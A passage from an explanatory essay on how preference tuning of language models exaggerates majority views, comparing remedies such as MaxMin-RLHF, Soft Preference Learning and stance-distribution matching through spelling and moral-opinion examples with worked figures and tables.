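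These results also do not show that a model adopts the values of a dialect's speakers just by learning the dialect, since the training supplied both. To find out, researchers could train one copy of the model only on the translated articles, which have the dialect but little local opinion, and another on the invented characters' essays rewritten in Modern Standard Arabic. If the first copy's values moved towards Egypt's, language and values would be linked in the way a spelling test requires.

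### Adding raters to a single reward model

Recruiting more varied raters does little to protect minority preferences if developers pool the ratings. Chakraborty and colleagues trained reward models on choices by two simulated groups with conflicting preferences, and varied the groups' relative sizes. The table shows how often each reward model predicted the groups' choices correctly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

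| Majority to minority raters | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% |

Increasing the minority's share of raters from one in eleven to one in three improved accuracy for the minority by only seven points, which was still slightly below chance.

Tuning then exaggerates whatever lead the majority keeps. Suppose that 80% of one group and 20% of another condemn gambling, and that the second group supplies 10% of the raters, so that 74% of all ratings condemn it. At β = 0.1, with an evenly split base model, an ideally tuned model defends gambling about once in 35,000 answers. If the second group supplies 30% of the raters, 62% of ratings condemn gambling, but the model still defends it in only 0.7% of its answers. The minority view stays rare in the model's answers until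 the ratings are nearly even, and becomes the usual answer soon after they tip in its favor.

British spelling could respond much better to the same remedy, because most raters don't object to it. If 90% of raters choose between spellings at random and the other 10% are Britons who pick *colour* 95% of the time, 54.5% of the choices favour *colour*. By the same formula, the share of *colour* rises from 25% in the base model to 67% in the tuned one. Real training may fall short of the formula's prediction, as it did when a minority of raters wanted shorter film reviews. Still, a developer who saw British spelling recover after hiring a few British raters could wrongly conclude that minority moral views had recovered too.

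### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues' remedy, MaxMin-RLHF, models each group's preferences separately. Developers usually don't know which group a rater belongs to, so the method infers it from the ratings.

1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign every rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices.
3. Retrain each reward model on the raters assigned to it, and repeat the assignment until it settles.
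4. At each step of tuning, find the group whose reward model gives the language model the lowest average score, and adjust the language model to raise that score. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model still applies.

The rule comes from the egalitarian principle that a society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible. The researchers tested it on Tulu2-7B with three pairs of groups, again using GPT-4 to simulate the raters. GPT-4 also judged whether each group would prefer the tuned models' answers or the original model's. With a pooled reward model and ten majority raters for each minority rater, the minority preferred the tuned model's answers 45% or 46% of the time. With MaxMin-RLHF, it preferred them 56% to 60% of the time, and the majority's figures were slightly higher too.

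Each percentage comes from only 50 prompts and could easily be off by several points, but the minority gained at least ten points in all three cases. The groups were also more uniform than real groups, because everyone in a group had the same instructions. The groups disagreed about the style of an answer rather than about morals. In an earlier test on film reviews, a single model could please everyone by being both positive and brief.

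Moral views are often incompatible. Suppose one group wants an answer to condemn gambling and another wants it to defend gambling, and each scores its preferred answer 1 and the other 0. The worst-off group's average score is highest when the model gives each answer half of the time, whether the smaller group is 40% of the population or 2%. The method therefore protects minorities without representing them in proportion, and a tiny group that approves of slavery would also get half of the answers on that subject.

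Training a reward model on comparisons determines only the gaps between its scores. Adding 5 to every score in one group's model would therefore fit the ratings equally well, but it could change which group counts as worst off. The groups' scores need a common scale before anyone can compare them, and choosing that scale is partly an ethical decision.

### Separating variety from the pull of the base model

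Slocum and colleagues leave the raters alone and change the objective. The usual KL penalty does two jobs at once. It rewards entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more answers, and it penalises answers that were improbable under the starting model. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives each job its own strength. The model maximises

average reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy

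where the cross-entropy is higher when the starting model would rarely have given the tuned model's answers. Setting α equal to β restores the ordinary penalty. For two answers, the best possible model gives y with a probability proportional to

b^(β/α) × p^(1/α)

where b is the starting model's share of y and p is the share of raters who prefer it. In this formula α, rather than β, controls how much tuning exaggerates the majority. With 80% of raters on one side, an evenly split starting model and β = 0.1, the majority view gets 99.9999% of answers at α = 0.1, 94% at α = 0.5 and exactly 80% at α = 1.

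The next table applies α = 1 to the four cases from the earlier discussion of the mathematics, with β still at 0.1.

| Case | Majority share before tuning | Raters who prefer the majority form | After ordinary tuning | After Soft Preference Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Spelling, indifferent raters | 75% | 50% | 75% | 53% |
| (b) Spelling, slight preference for *color* | 75% | 55% | 96% | 58% |
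| (c) Spelling, slight preference for *colour* | 75% | 45% | 29% | 48% |
| (d) Moral question, 80/20 split | 50% | 80% | 99.9999% | 80% |

The method nearly matches the raters in every case, but it discards most of what the starting model learned about proportions. In case (a), British spelling rises from 25% to 47% although the raters were indifferent. Measured against the training text, amplification is about −1. The method treats the raters' indifference about spelling as a preference for an even split, which few people would have asked for.

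The same setting also preserves the raters' mistakes. Slocum and colleagues accept this trade-off and report that the method works best somewhere between α = β and α = 1. They tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct at a range of settings and compared three measures of quality with three measures of variety. Quality eventually fell as variety rose, but in all nine comparisons it fell less than when they raised the ordinary temperature. Even at the highest settings, the answers were mostly intelligible.

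Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium mathematics problems, but Soft Preference Learning outperformed it by 10% on hard school problems when the model was allowed 128 attempts. A model that tries several approaches is more likely to find one that works. This benefit may not carry over to moral advice, since someone who asks for it usually gets only one answer.

These experiments measured variety in general. Soft Preference Learning still needs one test that counts regional spellings and another that checks whether a moral view held by 20% of raters appears in about 20% of answers.

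### Setting a target mix of views

Matching the raters is not enough if they don't resemble the population a developer wants to serve. Dierking and colleagues' method, stance-distribution matching, lets the developer specify the desired mix of stances directly. It keeps the usual reward and the usual penalty for drift, and adds a second penalty that grows as the mix of stances in the model's answers moves away from the target. In theory, this changes only how often each stance appears. Among answers that take the same stance, the model still favours the ones it would have favoured after ordinary tuning.

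The stance penalty does not guarantee the target split, because a large enough reward gap can outweigh it. Suppose the target is 70/30, but 80% of raters prefer the larger side. With the penalty weights that Dierking and colleagues used, the best possible model takes the larger side about 90% of the time. A stance penalty ten times stronger lowers that to 73%. In both cases the model still sometimes takes the smaller side, whereas ordinary tuning with the same weak drift penalty would eliminate that side.

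One language model decides which prompts involve the value in question and rates each answer on a scale from 1 for one side to 7 for the other. Training compares the pooled ratings with the target. Pooling needs fewer samples than checking each prompt separately, but a model could meet an even target for permissiveness by always condemning gambling and always approving of drinking alcohol. Someone who asked only about gambling would never see the permissive view.

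The researchers reported two preliminary runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each run rewarded one side of one cultural value and set a target for another.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded value | Achievement | Enjoyment |
| Default on the rewarded side | 43% to 97% | 82% to 91% |
| Value with a target | Hierarchy | Individualism |
| Divergence from the target (0 is a perfect match) | 0.58 to 0.24 | 1.12 to 0.67 |

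The first run is encouraging because the rewarded default collapsed as usual while the other value moved more than halfway to its target. In the second run, most of the gain came from a drop in neutral answers from 24% to 14%. Both targets gave neutral answers no weight, so the method discouraged the balanced responses that many people would want on a contested question. A developer could include balanced answers in the target but would have to decide how many.

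Dierking and colleagues leave open how to choose targets and whether the method preserves steerability. Recognition training, which restored lost steerability in their other experiments, might complement the method, but they haven't tested the combination. Nobody appears to have tried a version for spelling, though it would be easier to build because a word count could replace the language model that rates the answers.

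### Which remedies carry over?

The table sorts the remedies by what somebody has to supply before using them.

| Remedy | What somebody must supply | Trial with language | Trial with values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences copied in both spellings | A list of variants | T5 | None |
| Larger tokenizer vocabulary | A list of variants | None | Not applicable |
| Dialect text converted by rule | A list of dialect features | Comprehension only | None |
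| Sampling text by region | A share for each region | None | None |
| Models of communities | A list of communities, and their shares if the answers are to match a population | None | Surveys of opinion |
| MaxMin-RLHF | The number of groups | None with regional variants | None |
| Soft Preference Learning | Raters who resemble the intended population | General variety only | None with a known moral split |
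| Stance-distribution matching | A target mix | None | Two preliminary runs |

The remedies that depend on a list do not carry over to moral views, for the same reason that a spelling converter doesn't.

Soft Preference Learning carries over most directly to moral views, because it changes the step that exaggerates majorities and needs no information about the answers' content. But it would also preserve a defence of slavery in proportion to its support among raters, unless the developer dealt with that separately.

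Regional sampling, stance-distribution matching and the weighted version of the community models can be adjusted to any share, so they can be applied to moral views only after someone has decided which views deserve a share. That decision is implicit in MaxMin-RLHF, which gives every group an equal claim, and the developer still chooses how many groups there are.

Spelling could still help check whether a new objective works. If raters are indifferent and the starting model writes *color* 75% of the time, Soft Preference Learning at α = 1 and β = 0.1 should raise *colour* from 25% to about 47%. A word count would show fairly quickly whether it had. If *colour* stayed near 25%, there would be little reason to expect the same training run to preserve a 20% minority view on gambling.
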